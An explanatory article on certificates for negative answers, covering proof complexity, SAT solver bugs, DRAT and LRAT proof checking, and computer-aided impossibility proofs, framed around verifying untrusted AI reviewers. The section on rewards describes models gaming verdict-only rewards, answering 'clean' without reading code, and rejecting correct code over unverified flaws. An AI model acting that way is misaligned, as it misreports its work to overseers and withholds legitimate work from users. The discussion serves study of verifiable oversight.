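# How to check an untrusted AI's negative answers: certificates for "impossible" and "no flaw found"

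## Why "there is none" is harder to check than "here is one"

People often ask computers whether something exists, such as a bug in a program, a solution to a set of constraints, or a way into a network. A positive answer usually includes the thing itself, which anyone can examine, but a negative answer usually comes with no evidence. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly by designing programs that produce evidence for their negative answers. Such evidence matters more now that AI models review code, look for security holes and prove theorems, often at a scale that no user could repeat by hand.

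A code reviewer, human or AI, checks two programs for overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. For the first program, the reviewer reports "line 40 overflows, run this input". A sceptical reader can run the input, and if the program crashes at line 40, this confirms the claim, whether the reviewer was careful, lucky or dishonest. For the second program, the reviewer reports "no overflow anywhere". The sceptic can try a few hundred inputs and see no crash, but a program with one rare overflow would probably pass the same test. Unless the sceptic redoes the review, they have to decide how far to trust the reviewer.

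"Line 40 overflows" is an existential claim, which is true if at least one input causes the overflow. Such an input is a witness, meaning an object that proves a positive answer when someone inspects it. "No overflow anywhere" is a universal claim about every possible input, so one input that causes an overflow refutes it, but no single harmless run can prove it.

Without a witness, a positive answer is only slightly easier to check than a negative one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often rejected correct code when judging whether it met its requirements. Most of these rejections cited flaws the models had not verified or requirements that nobody had stated.

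### What testing can settle

In the best-known statement of the problem, Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible pairs, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be correct because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish the circuit's correctness by treating it as a black box, without reasoning about its internal structure.

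The remark has exceptions. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A programmer can also sort the inputs into classes, prove that a function correct for one member of a class is correct for the rest, and then test one member of each. So the obstacle is the number of cases that remain untested.

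### A formula with no solution

A very small logic problem has both the easy case and the hopeless one in it. Let x and y each be true or false, and ask for values that satisfy four conditions, or clauses, at once:

- x or y
- x or not-y
- not-x or y
- not-x or not-y

There are four ways to assign the values, and each of them breaks a clause.

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not-x or not-y |
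| true | false | not-x or y |
| false | true | x or not-y |
| false | false | x or y |

The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true. Anyone can confirm this in a minute without trusting whoever first said so. A few steps of logic give the same result without the table. All four clauses are necessary, because removing any one makes the assignment in its row a solution.

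Each added variable doubles the table. With 300 variables it has 2^300 rows, about 2 × 10^90. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would need around 2 × 10^72 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A positive answer is still easy to check at this size, because a solution is a list of 300 values that a program can test against the clauses almost instantly.

The table is impractical at 300 variables, but other evidence may still be short. Suppose a formula begins with the clause "x1", continues with "not-x1 or x2", "not-x2 or x3" and so on up to "not-x299 or x300", and ends with "not-x300". The first clause makes x1 true, the second then makes x2 true, and after 300 steps x300 must be true, which contradicts the last clause. Written out in full, this argument fits on a few pages, while the table would have 2^300 rows.

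Engineers can translate a question for the code reviewer, such as "does some input make line 40 overflow?", into a puzzle of this kind, a formula whose solutions are the offending inputs. As Van Gelder explains in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, a satisfying assignment then amounts to a bug, while unsatisfiability means that no bug exists, at least for the property in question.

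### Certificates and checkers

The 300-step argument is a certificate, which is data supplied with an answer that lets someone check the answer without trusting its source. A checker is a program that reads a certificate and accepts or rejects it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that for complex tasks only programs that supply certificates are satisfactory, and opens with an example simple enough to do on paper.

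Suppose a program is given some points, with lines joining some of them, and asked whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the colouring proves it. If the answer is no, the program can supply a closed loop made of an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate around a loop, but after an odd number of lines the starting point would need the opposite colour, so this one loop rules out every possible colouring. The reader only has to check that the drawing contains the loop, and doesn't need to know the theorem that every uncolourable drawing contains an odd one.

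A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if every true claim can be demonstrated in a way it accepts. A useful checker needs both properties, since rejecting everything is enough for soundness and accepting everything is enough for completeness.

For negative answers, failures of soundness are the dangerous ones because they let a false "no bug" through. Failures of completeness are slow and frustrating to work around. Wayne ran into one with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. His program had just found an element in a list, but the prover rejected the code without extra hints because it could not rule out that the list was empty.

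The truth table is a good certificate by these standards because it is sound and complete, and a program can check it in time proportional to its length. Its only defect is its length, and the theory of the subject is largely about whether a shorter certificate always exists.

### NP, coNP and the length of certificates

In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time are at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Beame's *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* uses the example of whether 1906001 is the product of two smaller numbers. Finding the factors takes some effort, but anyone who can multiply can check that 1906001 = 1009 × 1889. "Does this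 formula have a solution?" is also in NP, with the solution as witness.

The class coNP, by contrast, contains questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable witnesses. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a single solution proves that the answer is no. The definition doesn't guarantee a short certificate for a "yes" answer, which here would have to prove that the formula has no solution.

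Whether short certificates exist for that case is the question of whether NP equals coNP. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) shows that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a short proof for every tautology, a formula that is true under every assignment. A proof system here is, in effect, any sound and complete certificate format that a program can check in time polynomial in the certificate's length. The result also applies to unsatisfiable formulas, because they are the negations of tautologies.

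If such a system existed, its proofs would be short witnesses for unsatisfiability, which would put that question in NP. A program can quickly translate every other question in coNP into one about unsatisfiability, so the rest of coNP would be in NP too. Conversely, if NP and coNP are equal, unsatisfiability is in NP, and the witnesses this guarantees form a proof system with short proofs.

Most researchers conjecture that NP and coNP differ. If they do, no proof system gives short certificates for every unsatisfiable formula. For any certificate format and any fixed power of the formula's length, some unsatisfiable formula needs a longer certificate. Typical formulas from engineering may still have short ones. Many particular formulas do, including the 300-variable chain and any formula, however large, that contains the four clauses about x and y. Every unsatisfiable formula also has a certificate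 of some length, since its truth table would serve in principle. The conjecture covers only certificates that a reader checks alone, not exchanges in which the reader can question the prover.

Cook and Reckhow's conjecture that no conventional proof system has short proofs for everything remains unproved. Researchers have tried to establish it for stronger and stronger systems, but according to *Efficient adversaries* (2026), the existing results cover only very weak ones. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle the more famous question of whether P, the class of questions a computer can answer quickly, differs from NP. That question was also open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, noted that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ.

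The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture, is roughly that any method for solving formulas with three entries per clause needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved the hypothesis, and published a manuscript and a version written for the proof checker Lean, as Popular AI reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Outside researchers were still examining the work when that report appeared. A disproof would not show that P equals NP, but the announcement is a good reason to say only that the truth table fails at 300 variables, not that every method must fail in the same way.

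### Three ways for a "no" to be wrong

If the code does contain an overflow, there are three possible explanations for why the reviewer reported none. The search may have been incomplete because the reviewer skipped a file, or ran out of time and reported the result so far. The search may have been designed to be thorough, but an error in the tool lost a case. Even experts make such errors. McConnell and colleagues recount that the LEDA software library had a bug in its program for testing whether a network can be drawn flat without crossing lines, which persuaded two of them that such libraries should be designed to supply certificates. Finally, the reviewer may have misreported, either by seeing the overflow and keeping quiet or by never looking.

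Without a certificate, each of these failures needs its own remedy. More searching doesn't fix a broken tool, and a perfect tool doesn't help if its operator lies about the output. With a certificate, we don't need to know which failure is present, because the checker reads only the claim and the certificate. If a drawing has a two-colouring, it contains no odd loop, so even a careless or dishonest AI, or one using faulty code, cannot produce one that passes inspection. More generally, when a sound checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true, however it was reached.

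This is why certificates are appealing for AI. A user may not know how a model reached its answer or have a good way to find out whether the model was honest, but can still verify the answer by checking its certificate.

Even with a certificate, the reader has to trust that the checker is right and that the claim it checks is the one they care about. Van Gelder argues that the chain of programs checking programs must end in one so elementary that people are satisfied to inspect it themselves. Wayne notes that a proof establishes that code conforms to a specification, the exact statement of the property at issue, and that code can conform to a bad specification and still misbehave. When a checker rejects a certificate, the reader learns only that the certificate doesn't support the answer, which may still be true.

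### Rewards for finding and rewards for "all clear"

The same asymmetry affects how AI models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so what it learns depends on the scoring. Saghir's *The verification asymmetry* applies this to security. An attacking model submits an exploit, which either works or fails, so it can be scored immediately. A defending model looks at an alert and answers "all clear". At that moment, a correct "all clear" looks the same as a missed attack, and the difference may surface months later or never.

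Rewarding an AI for finding something also takes some care. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that learn to build an input that triggers a given bug. A crash alone was too weak a test, since large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways. The developers therefore compared the error type and crash location with a reference report on the intended bug. They decided against using a language model as judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs. These engineering problems have solutions because there is an input to run.

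For "all clear" answers, the usual substitute is a set of examples with known labels. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) included repaired versions of vulnerable code among its harmless examples. The "harmless" label may be wrong for such code, because repairing one bug doesn't rule out others that nobody has found.

Even with accurate labels, training may reward only the verdict. If nineteen functions in twenty are clean, a model that answers "clean" without reading anything is right 95% of the time. Nie and colleagues warn that training guided only by the final verdict is unstable and prone to reward hacking, in which a model collects the score without doing the task. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained with such a reward drifted into predicting verdicts without evidence. The remedy was to score the evidence too, by checking the code a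 model cited against a map of the program. This discourages invented evidence, but it cannot show that the model looked everywhere it should have.

Another approach is to train an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker's actions are known, so the defender's "all clear" can be checked against them. Saghir thinks this is powerful but not enough, because the defender learns only about attacks that the attacker can produce. The defence is therefore complete only if the attacker can produce every possible attack, which is another universal claim.

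If a model had to back each "no" with a certificate that a sound checker accepts, the reward for a negative answer would be as reliable as the reward for a working exploit. This is feasible for many unsatisfiable formulas. Certifying "no overflow anywhere" requires a specification and a proof, and a reviewer who has only read the code has neither.

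## SAT solvers: how wrong "unsatisfiable" answers led to required proofs

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula like the four-clause one has a solution. Modern solvers can handle many formulas with millions of variables, and according to Heule's *Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (2016), Intel and Microsoft use them to verify hardware and software. In verification, a wrong "unsatisfiable" lets a bug through, and for decades solvers gave that answer without anything a user could check.

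### Wrong answers from leading solvers

Results from a regular competition for SAT solvers show that wrong answers were a real problem. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva recall in *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking* that the solver SATzilla CRAFTED was wrong on several problems in 2007. At the 2010 SAT Race, a sister event, one of the 32 solvers dropped out because of wrong results, and three more gave wrong results in the finals.

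The main safeguard against wrong "unsatisfiable" answers was comparison with other solvers. The rules of the SAT Competition (2013) disqualified a solver that answered "unsatisfiable" on a formula for which another solver had found a solution. If no other solver found one, a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer without a proof would count as a success.

In a paper in *Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing* (2010), conference proceedings edited by Strichman and Szeider, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere searched solvers for such errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs. One generator produced random clauses with three entries each, another arranged the variables in layers, and a third built random circuits of logic gates and translated them into clauses. Each generator produced 10,000 formulas, and every solver had thirty seconds per formula.

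Of the 13 solvers tested from the 2007 competition, six failed, and five of them gave at least one wrong verdict. The sixth, RSat, which had won the competition's industrial category, only crashed. PicoSAT, the runner-up in that category, was wrong on two of the 30,000 test formulas. MiraXTv3, which runs several threads at once, was wrong on 22, and its verdict on a given formula could change with the timing of the threads. These failures took about five hours of testing to find.

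The 16 solvers from the 2009 competition did better. Two crashed and one printed invalid solutions, but no two of the 16 gave contradictory verdicts. In total, nine of the 29 solver versions in the fuzzing study failed. Fleury overstates this in *SAT solvers* (2024), which says the study found nearly all solvers to be buggy.

Some of the wrong verdicts were false claims that a solution existed. Brummayer and colleagues shrank one formula that triggered this error in PicoSAT from more than a thousand clauses to a handful. The shorter formula was obviously unsatisfiable, but PicoSAT still printed a "solution" to it. Another solver, March_ks, printed a "solution" to a different unsatisfiable formula and reported that it had verified it. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the solution against the formula.

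A false "unsatisfiable" is harder to catch, and even the fuzzing study had no direct test for it. The study accepted the answer when all the solvers agreed, on the grounds that they were very unlikely all to be wrong. That is reasonable for small random formulas, but solvers share a lot of code, and a bug in the shared code could make them all give the same wrong answer. *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) reports that 30 of the 36 solvers in the 2018 competition were descendants of a single program, MiniSat.

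### Resolution proofs and their size

The oldest kind of certificate for "unsatisfiable" uses a single rule, called resolution. If one clause contains y and another contains not-y, the rule joins the rest of the two clauses into a new clause. For example, "x or y" and "x or not-y" give "x". The rule is sound because either y or not-y must be false, so the rest of the clause containing it must be true.

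Three resolution steps refute the four-clause formula:

- "x or y" and "x or not-y" give "x".
- "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y" give "not-x".
- "x" and "not-x" give the empty clause.

The empty clause contains nothing that could be true, so no assignment satisfies it. Since every step follows from earlier ones, no assignment satisfies the original formula either.

A checker for such proofs only has to confirm each step, but it can still get a step wrong. Darbari and colleagues warn against cancelling two variables at once. Given "a or not-b" and "not-a or b", a checker could wrongly cancel both variables and derive the empty clause, although setting a and b to true satisfies both clauses.

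Resolution fits well with how solvers work. A solver guesses values for some variables and follows the consequences until it finds a solution or reaches a conflict, a clause that its guesses have made false. It then works out which guesses caused the conflict and records a new clause that forbids that combination. In principle, a series of resolution steps justifies each of these learned clauses, and a solver that learns the empty clause has shown that the formula is unsatisfiable.

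The competition first asked for such proofs in 2005, in a special track. According to Van Gelder, only one solver had any success, and its proofs were extremely long. They were long mainly because the solver's method for writing them down could take exponentially many steps, and repairing that method made some proofs thousands of times shorter. More solvers took part when the organisers repeated the track in 2007.

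The proofs were still enormous. Van Gelder's checker verified a 1,611-gigabyte proof. Heule estimates that a typical learned clause depends on about 400 earlier clauses, and a resolution proof has to list them all. Recording them can multiply a solver's memory use by a hundred. Some solvers also use shortcuts that resolution cannot express.

### Reverse unit propagation

A clausal proof lists the clauses that the solver learned, in order, without the steps that derive them. The checker has to work out why each clause follows.

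The usual test is reverse unit propagation, or RUP. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a unit clause has only one literal that could still be true, so that literal has to be true. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false. It then sets the remaining literal in each unit clause to true, which may create more unit clauses, and repeats. If a clause becomes false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause holds in every solution.

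For the four-clause formula, the whole RUP proof is "x" followed by the empty clause. To test "x", the checker assumes that x is false. The clause "x or y" then forces y to be true, which makes "x or not-y" false, so "x" passes. Testing the empty clause requires no assumption. The proven clause "x" and the clause "not-x or y" force y to be true, which makes "not-x or not-y" false.

Learned clauses pass this test automatically, because the solver learned each one by reaching a conflict in the same way. The solver therefore only has to print each clause as it learns it.

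The checker must now do more of the work, because it has to rediscover the reasons for every clause. In Van Gelder's tests, his program for expanding RUP proofs into resolution proofs was about 20 times slower overall than a tool that received the reasons as part of its input. On two families of formulas, its proofs were up to 110 times as long as the other tool's.

Later checkers cut much of this time. Solvers delete clauses they no longer need, and once proofs also recorded these deletions, checkers could delete the same clauses and had fewer to search. Checkers also began working backwards from the end of the proof. They test the empty clause first, note which clauses that test used, and continue backwards, testing only clauses that a later step used and skipping the rest. With these improvements, a checker called DRAT-trim takes about as long as the solver did, according to Heule.

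### How proofs became compulsory

The competition's organisers introduced the requirement in stages. In 2013 they required proofs only in separate tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) let entrants choose a resolution format, a RUP format with deletions, or a variant for solvers that search by systematic branching. It warned that resolution proofs were hard to produce and might exceed the 100 gigabytes of disk space allowed. RUP proofs were easier to add, typically needing only about ten extra lines of code in a solver.

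Every entrant chose a format based on RUP, so SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) accepted only DRAT, an extension of RUP. A few proofs that year still exceeded 100 gigabytes, so the organisers later allowed a binary version of the format, which takes about a third of the space.

From 2016, an "unsatisfiable" answer in the SAT Competition's main track counted only if it came with a valid DRAT proof, as Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo report in *SAT Competition 2016*. The rule can look newer because SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) announced that certificates would be required "this year" for everyone in the main track, and the organisers repeated the sentence in 2021 and 2022. But Heule already described proofs as mandatory in July 2016, and the SAT Race (2019) required them too.

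The rules still accepted only DRAT proofs in 2022. Proofs were still mandatory in the main tracks in 2025, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025).

### Clauses that do not follow from the formula

DRAT allows proof steps that RUP doesn't, because some of the best solving techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. If a problem is symmetrical, for instance, a solver can use symmetry breaking to consider only one of several mirror-image solutions. This discards some solutions, but if the formula has any, at least one remains. Heule gives the example of a problem about cliques in graphs that takes a solver one second with symmetry breaking and weeks without it.

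Each new clause in a proof of unsatisfiability only needs to preserve satisfiability, meaning that if the formula had a solution before the step, it still has one afterwards. If a chain of such steps ends in the empty clause, which has no solution, the original formula had none either. The resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT) rule is a quick test for whether a new clause preserves satisfiability.

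In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues illustrate the rule with a formula of eight clauses over four variables, which I will call a, b, c and d.

 Six of the clauses mention a:

- a or b or not-c
- a or c or d
- a or not-b or not-d
- not-a or not-b or c
- not-a or b or d
- not-a or not-c or not-d

Suppose the solver adds the clause "a". The RUP test fails, because assuming that a is false doesn't force any other variable's value. The RAT test then checks that every clause containing not-a would still be true if a changed from false to true.

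For the clause "not-a or not-b or c", the checker assumes that a is false and that the clause's other two literals are false, so b is true and c is false. Then "a or c or d" forces d to be true, which makes "a or not-b or not-d" false. The other two clauses containing not-a lead to conflicts in the same way. In any solution where a is false, every clause containing not-a therefore has another literal that is true. Changing a to true keeps those clauses satisfied and cannot make any other clause false, so if the formula has a solution, it has one in which a is true.

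### Pigeons, holes and proof length

The RAT rule also allows much shorter proofs. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which is that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula has one variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, clauses that put every pigeon in some hole, and clauses that forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. With ten holes, it has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

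Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for these formulas must grow exponentially with the number of holes. RUP proofs must also grow exponentially, because each RUP line stands for only a modest number of resolution steps. A solver that reasons only by resolution therefore needs exponential time on these formulas, whatever search strategy it uses.

People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can reason by induction. Suppose n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes without sharing. If the last hole has a pigeon in it, that pigeon can move to the last pigeon's hole. Removing the last pigeon and the last hole then leaves n pigeons in n - 1 holes, again without sharing. Repeating this leaves two pigeons in one hole, a contradiction. Resolution has no convenient way to describe the new arrangement, but extended resolution can define new variables for it, such as "after the move,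 pigeon 3 is in hole 5". Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the proof then has polynomial length.

A definition of this kind passes the RAT test because no earlier clause mentions the new variable. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo note that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, and that nobody has found formulas for which DRAT proofs must be long. But a short proof is useful only if the solver finds it, and choosing good definitions is difficult.

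### Hints and verified checkers

A DRAT checker may have to follow thousands of unit clauses to confirm one line of a proof. To do this quickly, it needs much of the same complex code as a solver, so it can have the same kinds of bugs and is hard to prove correct.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues got around this with a format called LRAT, in which each line also lists the clauses that the checker needs, in the order in which it needs them. In the files, numbers stand for variables and a minus sign for "not". With 1 for x and 2 for y, and the four clauses numbered in their original order, the LRAT refutation of the small formula is:

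```
5  1 0  1 2 0
6  0  5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which is "x", and the zero marks the end of the clause. The hints are clauses 1 and 2. The checker assumes that x is false and fetches clause 1 ("x or y"), so y must be true. It then fetches clause 2 ("x or not-y"), which is now false, and accepts clause 5 because of this contradiction. The second line adds the empty clause with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 ("not-x or y") then makes y true, and these values make clause 4 ("not-x or not-y") false.

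For each hint, the checker crosses out the literals that are already false and rejects the proof if two or more remain. It doesn't have to search for unit clauses, and a wrong hint cannot make it accept a false claim. For a RAT step, the checker also scans the formula once to check that the hints cover every clause containing the negated literal.

This procedure is simple enough to verify. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote one checker in Coq and another in ACL2, two systems in which a computer checks mathematical proofs about programs. They proved in Coq that if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever hints the checker received. So neither the solver nor the program that supplies the hints has to be trustworthy. Peter Lammich independently built a verified checker for a similar format in a third system, Isabelle.

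An alternative is to verify the solver itself, as Fleury did with IsaSAT. Fleury describes full verification as time-consuming and IsaSAT as slower than the best unverified solvers. A verified checker, by contrast, works with any solver that writes proofs in the right format, including later versions.

In experiments by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, DRAT-trim checked the proofs for 225 of 241 formulas and converted them to LRAT. The ACL2 checker accepted 212 of the converted proofs and rejected 11, while the other two runs failed for technical reasons. Hand inspection of the smallest rejected proofs confirmed that they were invalid. DRAT-trim had reported all 11 as correct, so the likely explanation is a bug in DRAT-trim, although the formulas may well be unsatisfiable. More defects in DRAT-trim and other checkers were discovered in 2026.

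A verified checker can be fast. The ACL2 checker processed about 207 megabytes of proof per minute, nearly as fast as DRAT-trim and sometimes faster. The Coq checker processed only 3 megabytes per minute and finished 161 of the 225 proofs within the 24-hour limit for each. Converting the proofs with DRAT-trim still took a large part of the total time. Fleury, Pollitt and Biere removed this step by changing the solver CaDiCaL to write the hints itself, without loss of performance, so checking can take less time than solving.

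Trusting an accepted certificate still means relying on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the certificate's conclusion to hold. Darbari and colleagues mention file operations, the compiler and the hardware. The translation of a circuit into clauses also belongs there, because the theorem is only about the formula.

### When most proofs broke the standard

Even the meaning of a DRAT proof turned out to be unclear. Under the format's definition, a checker should remove each clause that the proof deletes, but the leading checkers ignored deletions of unit clauses.

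They had a practical reason to do so, as Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo explain. Suppose a formula contains "x" and "x or y". A solver based on MiniSat records that x is true, deletes both clauses from memory because x satisfies them, and writes both deletions into the proof. But it keeps using the fact that x is true. A checker that followed the standard would discard this fact and might reject later steps. It is unknown whether solvers or checkers departed from the standard first.

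To measure the problem, Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo built a fast checker that applies every deletion and ran it on 3,605 proofs by solvers from the 2018 competition. It rejected 2,762 of them, about 77%. A bug in the new checker could easily cause so many rejections, so the checker also produced a small certificate for each one, showing that a particular step was invalid. A separate, simpler program confirmed all 2,762 certificates.

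Earlier work had shown that both readings of DRAT are sound, so a proof that passes under either one establishes that its formula is unsatisfiable. The mismatch matters more for proofs with RAT steps, because an extra clause can make a valid RAT step fail. If a solver correctly deletes a clause before such a step, a checker that kept the clause may reject the proof. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo supplied small patches that stop MiniSat and a later competition winner from writing the unwanted deletions into their proofs.

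### Proofs that no better solution exists

According to Fleury, there is a renewed push for more general proof formats. One use for them is MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT, in which a solver looks for the solution with the lowest cost. The answer "this solution has cost 7, and no solution has a lower cost" contains a positive and a negative claim. The solution proves the first. To prove the second, assuming whole-number costs, the solver adds the condition that the cost is at most 6 and shows that the resulting problem is unsatisfiable.

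Vandesande and colleagues write these proofs in VeriPB, a format that uses inequalities instead of clauses. True counts as 1 and false as 0, so "x or y" becomes x + y ≥ 1. A proof can add inequalities, multiply them, or divide them and round up.

In one of their examples, the cost is 3x1 + 5x2 + 5x3 + 6x4 and the best solution so far costs 7. The solver has discovered that if y1 is true, then x1 or x2 must be true, and if y2 is true, then x3 or x4 must be. If y1 and y2 are both true, the cost is at least 3 + 5 = 8, so no cheaper solution has both. The proof reaches this conclusion in a few lines of arithmetic:

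- Three times "not-y1 + x1 + x2 ≥ 1" plus five times "not-y2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 1" gives a sum of at least 8.
- The cost limit implies 3x1 + 3x2 + 5x3 + 5x4 ≤ 6.
- Together these give 3 not-y1 + 5 not-y2 ≥ 2.
- Dividing by 5 and rounding up gives not-y1 + not-y2 ≥ 1, so y1 or y2 is false.

Writing the proofs was practical in most cases. The solver could solve 701 problems without proofs, and it failed on only six of them when it also had to write proofs. The median increase in solving time was 19%, although one problem in ten took more than 4.61 times as long.

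The median proof took about 43 times as long to check as the solver took to solve the problem and write the proof. Of 695 proofs, the checker confirmed 485, reached its ten-hour limit on 202 and ran out of memory on eight. For those 210 problems, the user has a proof but still has to trust the solver.

Vandesande and colleagues consider the checking times too high for practical use. They expect improvements from a faster checker and tools that trim unnecessary steps, and they suggest adding hints so that the checker no longer has to do unit propagation.

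## Impossibility results in mathematics found by computer

Mathematicians also use SAT solvers, often to prove that some object cannot exist. Readers of a theorem want more evidence than a program's answer, so these results come with certificates, some larger than a hundred terabytes.

### Splitting the numbers up to 7825

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets with no triple in either. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. Such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7824 but not for those from 1 to 7825.

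The witness for 7824 is a list that assigns each number to one of two sets, and a program can check it in a second. For 7825 there is no such list, so the researchers wrote a formula with one variable for each number that belongs to a triple, true if the number is in the first set and false if it is in the second. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause prevents all three from being in the first set, and the other prevents all three from being in the second. The formula has 6,494 variables and 18,944 clauses.

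Two simplifications made the problem easier to solve. A number that belongs to only one triple can always go in whichever set breaks up that triple, so the researchers dropped such triples and repeated this until no more could be dropped. The two sets are also interchangeable, so they put 2520, the number that occurs most often, in the first set. They then divided the problem into a million cases, each of which assigns between 12 and 49 numbers to sets. Solving them all took about two days on 800 processor cores.

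The full proof contains a DRAT proof for each case, another that the million cases cover every possibility, and one for the simplifications. It takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 when compressed. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how to divide the problem into cases. With it, anyone could regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and check them in another 16,000. But Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to the file was dead by August 2026. Without the file, a sceptic must also repeat the division into cases, which originally took 21,900 processor hours.

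The breaking point at 7825 has a short explanation. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7824 that has 2520 in the first set, 5180 and 5865 are also in the first set, while 625 and 7800 are in the second. Since 5180² + 5865² = 7825², the number 7825 cannot join the first set, and since 625² + 7800² = 7825², it cannot join the second. Anyone can check this arithmetic with a calculator. However, the explanation relies on a negative claim, that no valid split with 2520 in the first set places those four numbers differently, and nobody knows a short proof of it.

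*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker that had been proved correct. Adding hints for this checker increased the size of the proofs from 175 to 389 terabytes. Checking them took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as solving the problem. According to the paper, this verifies the theorem, "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct".

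### The projective plane of order ten

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points, so a plane of order ten would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Mathematicians can construct planes whose order is a prime or a power of a prime, and a theoretical argument rules out order six. Ten was the first order that theory left undecided.

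In 1989, Lam, Thiel and Swiercz reported that a computer search had found no projective plane of order ten. The hardest part took about 27 months on one computer and three months on a faster one. Roy repeated the search independently in 2011 and also found none. Both searches used programs written specially for this problem, and neither produced a certificate. When Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) wrote *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, they learned that the earlier code and data were no longer available.

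Bright and colleagues redid the hardest part with SAT solvers. They represented the plane as a grid with 111 rows for the lines and 111 columns for the points, with a 1 wherever a line contains a point and a 0 elsewhere. They first filled a corner of six rows and 19 columns, then extended it downwards by 37 rows, and finally tried to complete the grid. There are 66 possible corners, if those that differ only in the order of their rows and columns are counted as the same. They eliminated 21 of these and found 639,075 ways to extend the other 45, none of which led to a complete plane.

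This argument needs a certificate that the list of partial grids is complete. Each time the solver finds a partial grid, it adds a clause forbidding that grid. When it has found them all, the enlarged formula is unsatisfiable, and a DRAT proof of this shows that the solver missed none. To avoid listing the same grid thousands of times, the solver also forbids rearranged copies of grids already on the list. The clauses forbidding these copies don't follow from the formula, so the DRAT checker must take them as given. Each therefore comes with a rearrangement of rows and columns that a separate program can use to confirm that the forbidden grid is a copy.

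Lam's team had counted 639,624 extensions. The two counts agree for 37 of the 45 corners, and for seven of the others the older count is higher. In one case it is 1,010, exactly double the new count of 505, which suggests that the old program failed to recognise copies. An error of that kind slows the search but doesn't cause it to skip any possibilities. But for the remaining corner, Lam's team counted 5,958 extensions and the new search found 8,040, so the original search probably skipped about 2,000 possibilities. Roy's total matched neither Lam's nor the new one. Nobody can say what went wrong without the old programs.

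The answer turned out to be right, since none of the extra grids can be completed. But the two earlier searches, which both found none, were weaker evidence than they seemed because they differed on what they had searched. The new proofs take up about 110 tebibytes (121 terabytes), and checking them took 33,000 processor hours, about twice as long as the main solving stage.

### The encoding gap

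A certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but someone still has to show that the formula expresses the theorem. This is fairly easy for the Pythagorean triples, because the program that writes the formula has only 19 lines and a person can check it by reading. Other researchers have since produced a formal proof that includes this step.

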